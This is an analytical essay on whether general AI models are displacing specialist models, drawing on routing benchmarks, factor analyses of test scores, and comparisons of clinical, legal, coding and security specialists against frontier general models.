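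Reusing the stored text of a 50,000-token conversation costs 2.5 cents on a general model that normally charges $5 per million tokens. Having a specialist read it for the first time would cost about 3.1 cents, assuming a tenth of the base price and the same cache multipliers. Switching would therefore cost more for that turn's input, and the difference would have to be recovered through a cheaper answer or over several turns. For this reason, OpenRouter's router favors adjusting the effort level over switching models when that is enough. The problem is smaller when the conversation returns to the earlier model. Srivastava cites a LiteLLM measurement in which 97.4% of five-minute caches still worked after a switch away and back.

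Some invented probabilities show how much all this weakens the evidence. Suppose that if general models absorb specialists, there is a 0.9 chance that a router pool contains only general models in price tiers. If specialists are flourishing, many of them work outside routers, so the chance of seeing the same pool is still 0.6. Someone who starts with even odds between the two views and then looks at one such pool should update to

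P(absorption) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The observation raises the probability of absorption only from 50% to 60%. Finding a pool with real specialists would be more informative. The probability of finding one would be 10% under absorption and 40% under the specialist ecosystem, so the probability of absorption would fall from 50% to 20%.

The seven rows of the table are far from independent. All of these routers serve mixed traffic, several offer the same models, and any developer can connect a specialist before the request reaches them. After the first two or three pools, the others add little, so multiplying the odds by 1.5 for every row, which would raise the probability of absorption to about 94%, would overstate the evidence. Records of every model call inside a sample of products would be much better evidence. If specialists were flourishing, the chance of finding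 almost none in such records might be 0.1 rather than 0.6, and finding almost none would then raise the probability of absorption from 50% to 90%.

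## How much models differ by task once overall strength is removed

Test scores can help show how much a router loses by ignoring the field of a request. In the terms of the two-pool example, this depends on how large the interaction is compared with the model effect, and how often it changes which model ranks first.

On Barnett's view, such changes should be rare. Drexler's narrow-model claim and the ecosystem view imply that specialists lead in their own fields, at least among models of similar cost. Perplexity's claim that rival general models have different strengths falls between these two positions. If models were commodities, those at the same price would do about equally well at everything.

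*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these expectations. It compares ten routers using answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. One pool has 20 small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on 15 datasets, and the other has 13 flagship models from eight providers, tested on ten datasets. The routers learned from 70% of the prompts, and the scores below are percentages of correct answers on the other 30%, averaged over five random splits.

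| | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The third row shows what a router would score if it always identified the dataset correctly and used the model that does best on it. This score is slightly inflated because the best models are picked using the test questions themselves, and one mathematics dataset has only 18 test questions. The oracle uses every model's results in advance to pick a correct answer whenever any model has one.

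### Twenty small models

Models of about the same size cost about the same to run, so the small pool comes close to the equal-price test. No model in it led on every task. Intern-S1-mini was best at logic puzzles, Qwen-Coder at short programming exercises, and Qwen3-8B at financial questions. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B led in science and medicine.

Choosing the best model for each dataset would have gained 5.1 points over using Qwen3-8B for everything. The best router, Avengers, gained 3.9 points by grouping similar prompts, much as UniRoute does, and using the model with the best record in each group. Li and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of routing comes from recognizing broad fields such as mathematics and code. However, one router scored nearly seven points below Qwen3-8B alone.

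The gain from choosing a model for each dataset is very uneven. Across all prompts, including those outside the test portion, Qwen3-8B trails the best model on each dataset by an average of 3.9 points. Two sets of short programming exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, account for 62% of that gap. On the other thirteen datasets, the average gap is 1.7 points.

Even those two sets are doubtful evidence of a specialty in code. On LiveCodeBench, which uses harder problems from programming contests, Qwen3-8B led with 67.7% and Qwen-Coder got 27.9%. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B solved 65% of the contest problems but only 25% of HumanEval's short exercises. A model that can solve contest problems should be able to write a short function, so the low score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its ability.

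The specialist models in the pool didn't consistently lead in their own fields either. Fin-R1, which its developers trained for financial reasoning, tied with Qwen-Coder for first place on the coding benchmark HumanEval. On the finance dataset, it came behind four other models, including Qwen3-8B, which scored 5.8 points higher, so a router that went by the models' labels would have sent it finance requests that other models handled better.

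### GPT-5 and its twelve rivals

GPT-5 was the best single flagship model. Li and colleagues report that the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, or 2.6 percentage points. The router with that gain cost about as much to run as GPT-5. At a cheaper setting, routing matched GPT-5's accuracy and cost 31.7% less. OpenRouter's commercial router did much worse than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was in its pool. The company has since replaced the version tested.

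GPT-5 led on seven of the ten datasets, so choosing a model by dataset could improve on GPT-5's results only in the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same list price, beat GPT-5 on all three.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench) | 16.7 | 34.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 48.5 | 54.5 |
| Difficult user prompts (ArenaHard) | 69.9 | 77.2 |
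| Average of the other seven | 74.9 | 63.1 |

This is horizontal differentiation by the textbook test, since buyers with different work would split between the two models at the same list price. Choosing correctly between just these two would have gained 3.1 of the 3.2 points available from choosing among all thirteen. But Gemini's total bill was 83% higher, even though the two had the same price per token. Both are general models, so the result is better evidence for Perplexity's claim about different strengths than for the narrow-model claim.

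The four-part sum from the two-pool example gives a typical (root mean square) model effect of 6.5 points and a typical interaction of 8.4 points for the twelve flagship models with complete scores. Overall strength explains only 38% of the variation that remains after allowing for the difficulty of each dataset. The rest includes specialty and chance, but also the effect of scores being more spread out on some datasets than on others. The models' scores range from 37% to 88% on one dataset but only from 78% to 87% on another, so a strong model gains more on the first even if the models rank in the same order on both.

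The interaction is therefore large, but it seldom changes which model comes first, because GPT-5 is 12 points above the average of the other twelve models. Without GPT-5, a perfect router that sent each dataset to the best of those twelve would score 65.9%, roughly the same as GPT-5 alone (66.0%), as Barnett's view predicts. That router would gain 5.1 points over Gemini, while a router that also had GPT-5 would gain only 3.2 points over GPT-5. The gain from routing by dataset depends on how far ahead the leading model is, and that changes with each release. All these flagship models date from 2025.

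### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

Even choosing the best model for each dataset leaves both pools more than 16 points below the oracle. Lu and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with 9 to 112 models in each pool. The best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, compared with 11.4 to 37.2 points for the best single models, so learned routing closed only a small part of the gap.

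The routers were hard to tell apart. On one benchmark with nine models and 5,000 test questions, the top five routers all scored between 68.31% and 68.38%. A router that only looks up the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them was among the leaders on every benchmark.

But some pairs of good routers chose different models for up to 70% of the questions and still had almost the same accuracy, because each solved about the same number of questions that the other missed. We would expect this if the routers recognize the strong models but choose among them nearly at random.

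Questions that only a few of the nine models could answer made up 14% of the test but accounted for 65% of the routers' gap to the oracle. On these questions, the routers chose the generally strong models about as often as on other questions, even though models across the pool gave the correct answers. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that routers mostly learn each model's average strength.

Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger model to process them and fine-tuned that model for the task. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points on average and remained 13.3 points below the oracle. They suggest that a router may need part of a model's attempt as input before deciding, which would make it more like a cascade.

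### Luck in the oracle's score

It is tempting to read the gap to the oracle as a measure of unused specialization. But an oracle, like a cascade with a perfect check, can gain from independent errors even if no model has a specialty. Suppose a pool contains three copies of the same model, each of which independently answers any question correctly 70% of the time. The oracle fails only when all three copies fail, so it scores

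1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

or 97.3%. Any real router scores 70% on average, because there is no difference between the copies to learn.

The problem gets worse with more models and with multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, the best small model in LLMRouterBench scored 59.3% and the oracle scored 97.0%. With twenty models guessing independently, the oracle would score 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. The real models' errors overlap more than random guesses do, but a high oracle score on such a test is almost no evidence of expertise.

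Lu and colleagues checked whether luck explained the gap between the oracle and the best router. They had each of the nine models answer the 5,000 questions ten times, and counted a model as right on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The best router's original accuracy was 68.4%, so about 93% of the gap remained.

This is good evidence against one kind of luck, where nine models that usually fail on a question give the oracle nine chances at a lucky correct answer. But the check can miss the opposite kind, where a model happens to fail on a question it usually gets right. In the example of the three copies, each copy would get at least six out of ten answers right on 85% of the questions, which would raise the oracle's score to 99.7%. Measured against the original 70%, the gap would grow from 27.3 points to 29.7, even though a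 router would still have nothing to learn. Measured against the new 85%, the gap would shrink to about 15 points, and with enough samples it would disappear. A better check would also score the routers on the majority labels.

Repeated sampling also can't remove accidents that happen the same way every time. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may choose option B in all ten attempts, and B will sometimes be right. About two thirds of the 5,000 questions test reading comprehension or open question answering, where the score often depends on how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model that writes "Paris, France" can score lower than one that writes "Paris". Shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the questions would show how much of the gap comes from such accidents.

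Some of the gap between the best router and the oracle presumably reflects real differences between models. One model may have learned a fact that the others missed, or may handle a certain kind of trick question better. But little of the gap can come from broad specialties, because it persists within fields. The best router was 6.5 points below the oracle on mathematics, 10.5 on general knowledge and related questions, and 15.6 on reading and question answering. If each field had a clear specialist, a router could send every question in the field to that model, and most of these gaps would close. The rest must come from luck or from differences much narrower than a field, and nobody has measured how much comes from each.

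### Why routers prefer expensive models

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, separate the two things that a router can learn. A router gives each model i a score for each request x, and they split this score into

Sᵢ(x) = S̄ᵢ + rᵢ(x)

S̄ᵢ is the model's mean score over all requests, so it reflects overall strength. The residual rᵢ(x) is the score for request x minus that mean. It contains any specialty the router has detected and the difficulty of the request, which acts much like a task effect.

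Lai and colleagues then took cases in which an expensive and a cheaper model did equally well, and counted how often the router scored the expensive one higher. An unbiased router would do so half the time. They repeated the count using only the means, then only the residuals.

| Type of router | Full score | Mean only | Residual only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each model's result | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
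| Looks up similar past requests | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranks pairs of models | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Predicts the winning model | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

For the first three types, the mean preserved or strengthened the preference for expensive models, while the residual showed almost none. These routers overpay because they have learned that the expensive model is usually better, and they choose it even when a cheaper one would do equally well. The fourth type shows much less bias, partly because its training labels depend on how the developers break ties between equally good models.

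The residuals in the table could still reflect some knowledge of specialties. The two models did equally well in all these cases, so even a router with perfect knowledge of both would have no reason to choose the expensive one, and its residuals could also come out near 50%. Lu and colleagues' record of how the routers behaved on hard questions is better evidence that the routers detect few specialties.

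Models with different prices often did equally well. On RouterBench, a widely used set of routing data, at least two models with different costs tied for the best result on 94.7% of requests. The figure was 93.2% on a benchmark with images and 97.0% on one with a larger pool of models. It was only 14.2% on MixInstruct, where exact ties are rare because answers are graded on a continuous scale. The MixInstruct figure ranged from 0.5% to 44.4% depending on how large a difference Lai and colleagues still counted as a tie.

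The high figures exaggerate how interchangeable the models are. A request counts toward them if any two models in the pool tie, and RouterBench has eleven models. Lai and colleagues also count a request that every model fails as a tie. RouterBench's models are also old. Li and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude among them, and describe its eight datasets as relatively simple. Today's cheap models would probably tie with expensive ones even more often on such questions, but less often on the long tasks that companies now give to agents.

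Ties are also much easier to find afterwards than to predict. Lai and colleagues trained a router, EquiRouter, to choose the better model when results differ and the cheaper one when they tie. On RouterBench, it matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of the cost, although with perfect hindsight GPT-4 would have been necessary for fewer than one request in five. On the other three benchmarks, it needed between 78% and 95% of the strongest model's cost, though two of them use model size as a stand-in for price. EquiRouter cost the least of the routers compared, but it still saved far less than the number of ties would suggest.

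### One general factor in test scores

Researchers can also measure specialization without a router. They arrange test scores in a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains.

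If the first component accounts for most of the variation and all its weights are positive, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern in human test results a general factor. Researchers often decide how many further factors are real by using parallel analysis, which keeps only those larger than the factors found in random data of the same size.

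In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used this approach in their work on observational scaling laws. They treated the main components of a table of scores as a space of capabilities and used it to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agent tasks. Later studies have looked more closely at how many dimensions such a space has.

The most recent analysis, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), uses scores from July 2026 for 96 configurations of frontier models (each a model at one effort setting) on twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, paid professional work and tool use. Three other papers from 2026 did similar analyses: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability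 + Claudiness*, by the research organization Epoch AI, analyzes the scores behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks.

| Source | Data | Variation explained by the first dimension | Dimensions that pass parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
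| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD dataset | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | Not given; one by a simpler rule |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | About half | 1, perhaps 2 |

A single dimension dominates in every row, as Barnett's view predicts, but its share depends heavily on the choice of models and tests. The 90% figure comes from only five benchmarks, while Epoch AI's lower figure comes from a much more varied set.

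The number of dimensions varies even more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used parallel analysis on scores from an open leaderboard and kept five factors, or six after allowing for model size. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a different rule for deciding how many to keep.

### Comparing models of the same age

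Much of the general factor may reflect progress over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so a table with both will show a strong general factor even if models of similar age, which are the ones customers usually choose between, have very different strengths.

Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. The low share of overall strength among the flagship models in LLMRouterBench, which all date from about the same time, also suggests that the share is smaller when differences in release date are removed.

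Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.79 between two tests in the same field means that two randomly chosen models swap places from one test to the other about 20% of the time. For tests in different fields, the correlation of 0.68 means they swap about 25% of the time, only five percentage points more. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, so models of the same age probably swap places more often in both cases.

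*DEPART* (2026) found much more variation by task. It divided the variation in multilingual test scores into parts, much like the four-part sum. The identity of the model explained 66.7% of the variation on tests of language understanding, so overall strength is a good guide to performance on them. It is a poor guide on the other group of tasks, where the interaction between model and benchmark explained 46.3% of the variation. That interaction was typically about 12 points, twice the typical difference in overall strength, so rankings would often reverse.

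### What the smaller factors are

The dimensions that remain after general strength is removed don't look much like professions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the second dimension explains 7% of the variation. It separates school-level word problems and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Since mathematics appears on both sides, the dimension seems to reflect the difficulty or style of the questions more than their subject.

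Models that score high on Epoch AI's second dimension, which is borderline significant, are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The dimension is called "Claudiness" because the top five models are all versions of Claude, while the bottom five are all from OpenAI. Zhu found a somewhat similar split when extracting three factors, with the four tests of professional and agentic work grouping together. However, parallel analysis supported only one factor.

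These smaller factors can still be useful to a router, though they add only a little information to a model's average score. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on one of the professional or agentic tests from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. That improvement was statistically reliable with simple linear methods, but the average predicted better than the factors with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

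A legal or medical factor would have been hard to detect in any of these analyses. A factor can appear only if several benchmarks measure it and the models differ on it. The usual collections have many tests of mathematics and code but few of law or accountancy, and they cover mostly general models. A table that included fifty specialist models and several tests for each profession might reveal such factors.

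Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension dominates, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the data and training each requires. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

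If the general factor is deep, each new general model threatens a specialist's lead, and the specialist has to keep up with every improvement in general ability. If it is contingent, general models are strong only in the fields their developers have paid to cover, so a specialist could keep its lead in a field that the large companies consider too small to be worth the expense.

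## Whether specialist models beat or undercut general ones

A specialist model can win work by giving better results than the best general model, or results about as good for less money. Barnett's compression argument already allows for specialists that are only cheaper, so evidence about quality matters more for the narrow-model claim than evidence about savings.

### Early specialists and GPT-4

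In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on text that was about half financial documents. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but it soon outscored BloombergGPT on most of the public tests where researchers compared them. In medicine, Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but by the end of the year Microsoft researchers had reached 90.2% with GPT-4 through prompting alone. GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, so the finance comparison mainly shows that training on financial text didn't make up for a smaller scale.

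Later tests of fine-tuned models mostly had similar results. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about treating HIV, medically fine-tuned models did no better than general ones, except for Google's MedGemma, which often came second. The paper suggests that training narrowly on journal articles and clinical notes can weaken the broad language skill a model needs for ambiguous cases. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) likewise finds no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in daily practice. Fin-R1's weak results in finance fit the same pattern.

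### Two clinical comparisons with opposite results

Commercial products for doctors are the best candidates for specialist models that beat frontier models. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a test comparing two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions.

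| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500, but the gaps on HealthBench were large. Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real queries from physicians, without knowing which system had written each answer. They again rated the general models higher than the clinical products, which did about as well as Google's AI search summaries.

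Soon afterwards Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the general models could search the web. The main measure was

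win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For accuracy this was 24.7% for OpenEvidence, −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini in about 39% of comparisons and lost in about 17%, and the physicians rated the rest about equal. GPT-5.5's short answers may have lowered its score. It wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. The other three wrote answers of similar length, so length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini.

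The studies may disagree because their questions came from different places. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU group took its real queries from a version of ChatGPT for organizations. Each kind of product therefore won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of product. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the physician Adam Rodman says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, both studies could be right, and doctors are already routing questions by kind of task themselves.

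That can't be the whole explanation, because both groups also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence came far behind the general models there in the NYU study, but had a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy when Feng and colleagues tried 187 HealthBench questions. A panel of three AI models scored each answer separately in the NYU study, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers side by side. But AI judges don't necessarily favor general models. When Feng and colleagues gave AI models the same pairs that the physicians had seen, the AI judges generally agreed on the best system and disagreed about the others. Whether answers are scored separately or compared side by side may matter more than who judges them. The two groups also tested different versions of most of the models.

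There are reasons to doubt both studies. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the participating physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the graders already had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. Peer reviewers of the NYU study objected that the general models had trained on the benchmarks' answers, so the researchers added the 100 real queries. OpenEvidence says that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests.

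Even a clear win for OpenEvidence would be weak evidence for the narrow-model claim, because the company hasn't published what model its product is built on. It could be a general model with a good medical library and search engine. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customization, and they gave the general models little clinical prompting. OpenEvidence's largest win difference, 38.8%, was for the quality of its sources, which would fit this explanation. But the physicians in that analysis saw the answers without citations, so they could judge only the sources mentioned in the text.

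### Law without a legal specialist

The recent scores for legal work are only for general models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* includes a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and a clinical reasoning benchmark.

| | Legal work | Clinical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.7% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5% | 60.5% |

Grok 4.7 came first in law and last in medicine, which fits Perplexity's claim that general models have different strengths. Cursor helped train Grok 4.7 and chose which results to publish, so the model might do worse on other tests. The best general model scored below 20% in law, so a good legal specialist would have plenty of room to do better.

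### The end of OpenAI's separate coding models

Coding has the longest record of one supplier offering both specialist and general models. OpenAI withdrew its first coding models, called Codex, in 2023 and later reused the name for a new line. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without a general version of GPT-5.3, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* notes. A month later, OpenAI merged the coding model into GPT-5.4. In The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's Romain Huet confirms that there is no longer a separate coding line.

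OpenAI will switch off GPT-5.3-Codex in April 2027 and recommends the general model GPT-6 Sol in its place. OpenAI also gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a general model but only three before retiring a specialized variant such as Codex, which makes specialists a riskier choice for customers.

### Coding models from Cursor and Cognition

By contrast, two companies that sell coding tools began training their own specialist models. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Cognition makes Devin, an agent for software engineering. Both have mostly started from Kimi, a series of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot.

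Cursor's specialist model, Composer 2.5, scores close to GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost on CursorBench, a benchmark Cursor builds from real sessions in its editor.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 48.8% | $1.19 |
| Kimi 2.5, the model Composer started from | 31.9% | $0.87 |

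Composer doesn't beat the best general model, but it easily beats other models at its price. Every general model that cost less than $1.50 per task scored below 50%. Cursor's training also roughly doubled the score of the model Composer was built on.

Some of the saving may come from how Cursor sets its prices. Composer 2.5 used more steps and tokens per task than Kimi 2.5 but still cost less, so Cursor must charge less per token or reuse more stored text. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* reports that Composer 2 was about 86% cheaper per token than Composer 1.5, released only a month earlier. Cursor also has a strategic reason to sell its own model cheaply. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* points out that Cursor depends on models from two of its competitors.

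Composer does less well on other companies' tests. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 25.6% on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, compared with 43.0% for GPT-5.5. Cognition is a rival, but Composer also trailed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which neither company made, scoring 76.0% to GPT-5.5's 84.2%. It did better in an independent ranking of coding agents by Artificial Analysis, which put Composer 2.5 third, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer is evidently a strong model, but it may be weaker than GPT-5.5 on unfamiliar work.

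Cognition's specialist models have a similar record. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code. The table combines figures from Pan and colleagues with figures from three later Cognition announcements, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Version 2.0 of the benchmark is harder than version 1.1.

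| Specialist, 2026 | FrontierCode version | Score | Model it started from | Best general model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, July | 1.1 | 42.3 | Kimi K2.7 Code, 30.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 46.5 |
| SWE-2, September | 1.1 | 50.0 | Kimi K3, 44.2 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3 |
| SWE-2 Flash, November | 2.0 | 24.0 | Inkling-Small, 3.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5, 27.7 |
| SWE-2.1, November | 2.0 | 41.3 | Kimi K3 (the newer K3.1 scored 19.9) | Claude Opus 5.5, 47.3 |

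Cognition's training improved the starting model in each case where both scores are known, but each specialist still scored three to six points below the best general model. The results come from Cognition's own benchmark, where one would expect its models to do well.

SWE-2's main selling point was price. It scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 64% less, but it did much worse than some general models on harder tests. On Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 27.3% and Fable scored 55.8%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows SWE-2 falling from 50.0% on the old version of the benchmark to 23.9% on the new one, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. Specialists aren't the only models that struggle with harder work, since some general models did almost as badly as SWE-2, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which fell from 47.5% to 26.3%.

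Cognition also plots score against cost to find the models that no other model beats on both. For FrontierCode 2.0, it names only general models: Claude Opus 5.5 among expensive ones, and GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol among cheap ones. A week later it released its small specialist, SWE-2 Flash, which scored 24.0%, between Luna's 21.9% and Haiku's 27.7%. Small general models are a cheap specialist's most important competitors, and by this measure they had caught up.

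### A model that only looks for bugs

SWE-2 and Composer cover all of software engineering, which is a broad field. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, describe a much narrower specialist that reads a programmer's latest changes and flags likely bugs. They judged it by precision P, the share of flagged bugs that are real, and recall R, the share of real bugs that it flags. The usual way to combine them is

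F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. Early versions trained with this setting raised too many false alarms, so the developers lowered β to 0.5. A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 then scores 0.67, while one with the figures swapped scores 0.44. Both would score 0.53 at β = 1. In a second stage of training, the developers added a penalty for slowness, based on how long users waited before turning to something else.

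SWE-check closed an initial gap of 0.09 with Claude Opus 4.6 on new examples of the kind it had trained on. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which were new to it, the gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.29. SWE-check also ran about ten times faster than frontier models, and staff who had tried those models found the good ones too slow and expensive for checking code on demand. The supplier of a general model would have little reason to fit it so closely to a single button in a code editor. The specialist's advantage therefore seems real, but it depends on the work staying close to the training examples.

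A specialist model's speed can come from its hardware rather than its specialization. SWE-1.7 writes 1,000 tokens per second because Cognition runs it on Cerebras chips, and any open general model of similar size could run on the same chips.

### Specialists that become more general

Cognition credits much of SWE-2.1's improvement in coding to "targeting general intelligence and long-horizon workflows", which fits poorly with the idea that narrow training is best. General models led on all five coding tests for which Cognition published a full comparison. Kimi K3.1, the successor to the model that SWE-2.1 started from, beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.1 by 59.7% to 50.0%, though SWE-2.1 scored twice as high on FrontierCode.

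Cursor made a similar choice for its most capable model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist and Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, as the company's first model for more than software engineering. Grok 4.5's training data deliberately included research papers and other office work. Composer remains on sale as a smaller model, and *Grok 4.5 is now available!* recommends it for fast, inexpensive everyday coding. The specialist has in effect become Cursor's lower price tier, much as Barnett's compression argument implies.

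A lack of computing power may explain why Cursor started with a specialist model. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX, Cursor said that a lack of computing power had limited its training. If companies build specialist models mainly because they don't yet have the computing power to train broader ones, we should expect successful companies to build more general models as they grow.

### Skill and permission in security models

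Security variants of general models may differ from them only in having fewer restrictions. OpenAI's retirement notice for one such variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber-Preview, suggests that permission is a large part of the difference. OpenAI names a specific replacement for every other model on the list, but for this one it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on what the customer is cleared to use.

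Models that are better at coding also seem to be better at security. ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software through a known kind of flaw. SWE-2.1 succeeded on 27.3% of its tasks, up from 12.1% for SWE-2, which Cognition describes as a side effect of training for coding and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 34.5%. *Cognition's SWE-2.1 Doubles Its Coding Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cognition now offers a Cyber edition of SWE-2.1 for defensive work. Cognition is also setting up a program to share SWE-2 Flash's parameters with selected partners and researchers instead of publishing them, because of the risk of cyberattacks.

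A test score doesn't always show whether a model lacks a skill or refuses to use it. Muse Wonder scored higher than Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode (25.3% to 19.9%) but much lower on ExploitGym (2.3% to 20.7%). It may be bad at exploiting flaws, or it may refuse to try. A fair test would compare a security variant with the general model it came from, using only tasks that neither refuses. If they tied, customers would be paying for access to tasks the general model refuses, rather than for greater skill. The same test would work for variants sold to biologists.

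### Speech, proteins and weather

Specialist models are in a stronger position outside text and code. OpenAI folded its coding line into its general models but still has separate models for speech and images. When it retires Whisper, its old transcription model, in February 2027, customers are supposed to move to other transcription models, not to GPT-6. But within speech, the narrowest models are disappearing. OpenAI recommends replacing its text-to-speech models, which only read text aloud, with a voice model that can listen and speak.

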